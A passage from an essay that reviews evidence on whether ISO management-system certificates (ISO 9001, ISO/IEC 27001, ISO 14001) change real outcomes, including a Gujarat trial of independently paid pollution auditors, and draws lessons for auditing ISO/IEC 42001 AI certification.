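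Injuries are closer to the kind of outcome that matters for an AI standard, because they happen to people who had no say in the decision to adopt. The benefit for injuries was small, but ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so even a small improvement is more than the standard was meant to achieve.

### ISO/IEC 27001, share prices and data breaches

Of the older standards, ISO/IEC 27001 is the most similar to the AI standard. Both deal largely with software and data, and both use a list of controls and a statement of applicability. The evidence on whether ISO/IEC 27001 prevents security breaches is poor.

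*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 public announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Around the announcements, the companies' shares did better than overall market movements would predict, by a statistically significant margin. Investors apparently thought the certificate was good news, but they may have expected more contracts just as easily as fewer breaches, and they could not see the company's security from the inside.

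Claims that certification prevents breaches often ignore how few companies are certified. PECB, a certification company, published a white paper titled *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015* and urged companies to get certified. Even if the title is correct, it is weak evidence, because there were only about 24,000 certificates worldwide in 2014, by PECB's own figures. If one in 20 large companies held a certificate and certification had no effect on security, a list of 20 large breaches would still have about a 36% chance of containing no certified company.

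A student thesis by Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014 to 2015 and 2019 to 2024. It identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the groups of controls most relevant to prevention, which could help a security manager decide where to start. But because every organisation in the sample had a breach, the thesis cannot show how often certified organisations avoid one. That would require also counting the certified and uncertified organisations that had no breach.

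Even a good count of breaches would have some of the same problems as a count of AI incidents. For example, it could include breaches in departments that the certificate does not cover.

### Certificates without the practice

Averages can hide large differences between certified facilities. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes a 2011 study in which Aravind and Christmann measured how well facilities had put ISO 14001 into practice. Across the whole sample, environmental performance did not differ significantly between certified and uncertified facilities. High implementers did perform better than uncertified facilities. Low implementers, which had not invested much time or money in maintaining and updating their environmental management systems, showed no significant difference from uncertified facilities.

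This finding and Prakash and Potoski's finding that members pollute less on average could both be right. If 40% of certified facilities cut their pollution by 10% and the rest cut nothing, the average reduction is 4%, which a large study might detect and a smaller one might miss. The average would also change with the mix of good and bad implementers.

Aravind and Christmann's result shows that outsiders could not tell from the certificate alone whether a facility ran its management system well, because facilities that did and facilities that did not had both passed. The result does not prove that better implementation causes better performance, since a facility with capable managers and enough money may both run its system well and pollute less for other reasons.

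In *Decoupling of a management standard*, Georgiev and Georgiev (2023) studied 21 Bulgarian organisations with ISO 9001 certificates. They found that managers had deliberately bypassed some requirements that the organisations had formally adopted and were certified as meeting, mainly those on top management's commitment and on documents.

Suppose the standard requires senior managers to review the quality system every year. A quality officer could write the minutes of a meeting that never took place and have the director sign them. An auditor who read the minutes would think the review had taken place. To find out that it hadn't, the auditor would have to ask the director, without warning, what the meeting decided.

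Georgiev and Georgiev suggest that ISO should make its management standards more flexible. This makes some sense if the rules are a poor fit. For example, the owner of a small workshop who inspects every order personally may gain nothing from a written review, and customers will not suffer if it never happens. One could also conclude that auditors should check more carefully, because no one gets any assurance from a rule that companies can safely ignore.

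The second conclusion looks more important for ISO/IEC 42001. The standard's leadership clause comes from the same shared text, and most of what the standard offers a loan applicant is signed decisions. If the head of credit risk accepts a 15-point gap in approval rates by signing a document without reading it, the rest of the standard is unlikely to help the applicant.

The sample cannot show how common such behaviour is, and it covers only Bulgaria and an older edition of ISO 9001. But Boiral (2007) found something similar in nine organisations certified to ISO 14001. There was a gap between what managers said about the standard and what people did, and each organisation had reinterpreted it to fit its own aims and constraints. This gap is a reason for caution about existing accounts of ISO/IEC 42001, nearly all of which rely on what managers, consultants and certifiers say.

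### Changing who pays the auditor

Auditors should catch companies that hold a certificate without doing what the standard requires, but companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor known for strictness may lose customers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effects of changing this arrangement. Their trial covered compulsory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, but they point out that ISO 14001 auditors work under the same arrangement.

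Gujarat's rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. Yet plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

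The trial covered 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of them under new rules for two years, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
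- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants again, for a random 20% of readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took new measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

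| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of particles in smoke that were just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of the same that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings within the limit in auditors' reports, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. The last row is the best measure of false reporting because it compares the share of readings within the limit in the auditors' reports with the share in the engineers' measurements. This measure fell by about 80%, though the 39% in the first row shows that some auditors were still inventing convenient numbers.

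Audit firms that worked in both groups in the same year reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them directly. So the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

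The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, and the increase was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many of them remained over the limit. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The estimated effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

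Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the trial does not show which part mattered most. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomly assign the bonuses separately from the other parts. The trial also compared two kinds of audit, so it does not show whether conventional audits are better than none.

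The researchers later promoted the findings within Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which helped to fund the trial.

### How well does the comparison with AI work?

The case for applying these results to AI is that the audits work in a similar way. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its certifier, and can move to a competitor. ISO/IEC 42006 bars the certifier from also working as the client's consultant but doesn't change that arrangement. The Gujarat audits also had safeguards, yet false reporting was widespread. There is no particular reason to expect auditors to resist commercial pressure better when the client makes software.

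The differences are greater in what an auditor can measure. In Gujarat, two teams could sample the same chimney and compare the result with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If one team reported 140 and the other 300, at least one was probably wrong. Two auditors of the invented lender could both be honest and still disagree because they use different measures of bias. ISO/IEC 42001 also sets no such limit, so an auditor cannot falsely report that a company met one.

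This weakens the comparison but does not invalidate it. If the lender reports a gap of 15 points on a test it has chosen, an independent engineer can repeat the test on the same data and check the figure. Such spot checks would catch invented results and missing tests, but not a lender that honestly reports a measure chosen to make its model look good. No change in the auditor's pay would solve that problem either.

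Transparency is between easy and hard to check, since a spot checker can easily confirm that a care robot keeps a log, but not that its spoken explanations are true.

AI systems also change faster than factories. Under the new rules in Gujarat, engineers typically visited a factory about ten days after the auditor. A dye works changes little in that time, but a company may replace its language model, and is even more likely to have done so by the next yearly surveillance audit.

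Software is easier to check than smoke in one respect, though. An engineer can rerun an old model a year later if the company has kept an exact copy with its settings and test data, whereas nobody can measure last month's smoke again. The main exception is a model that belongs to an outside supplier, who may have withdrawn the old version.

The biggest difference between the older standards and AI standards may be the law behind them. Potoski and Prakash studied facilities that already had to obey clean air rules, and they say they are not claiming that ISO 14001 would still work if those rules were weaker. In Gujarat, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial, so an accurate report could be very expensive for a dirty plant. An accurate report that a hiring tool favours one group may cost its maker nothing if no law or contract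 sets a limit. The older results are therefore a better guide to AI in places where a regulator or a large customer will act on what the auditor finds.

Accreditors could copy the Gujarat reform for AI certificates by assigning certifiers at random, paying them from a fund to which all clients contribute, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Companies would object that a randomly chosen auditor may know nothing about their field, such as medical imaging, and that they do not want to show confidential models to a firm they did not pick. Accreditors could meet the first objection by choosing at random only among certifiers with the right expertise, and strict confidentiality rules would partly meet the second.

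A harder problem is that companies can leave a voluntary scheme. A plant in Gujarat risked closure if it filed no audit, though roughly 30% of the plants in the trial filed none in a given year. A company that dislikes its new ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can give up its certificate, and the companies with the most to hide would probably leave first. Customers could keep some of them in the scheme by requiring a certificate, but only if they rejected certificates from rival schemes with more lenient auditors.
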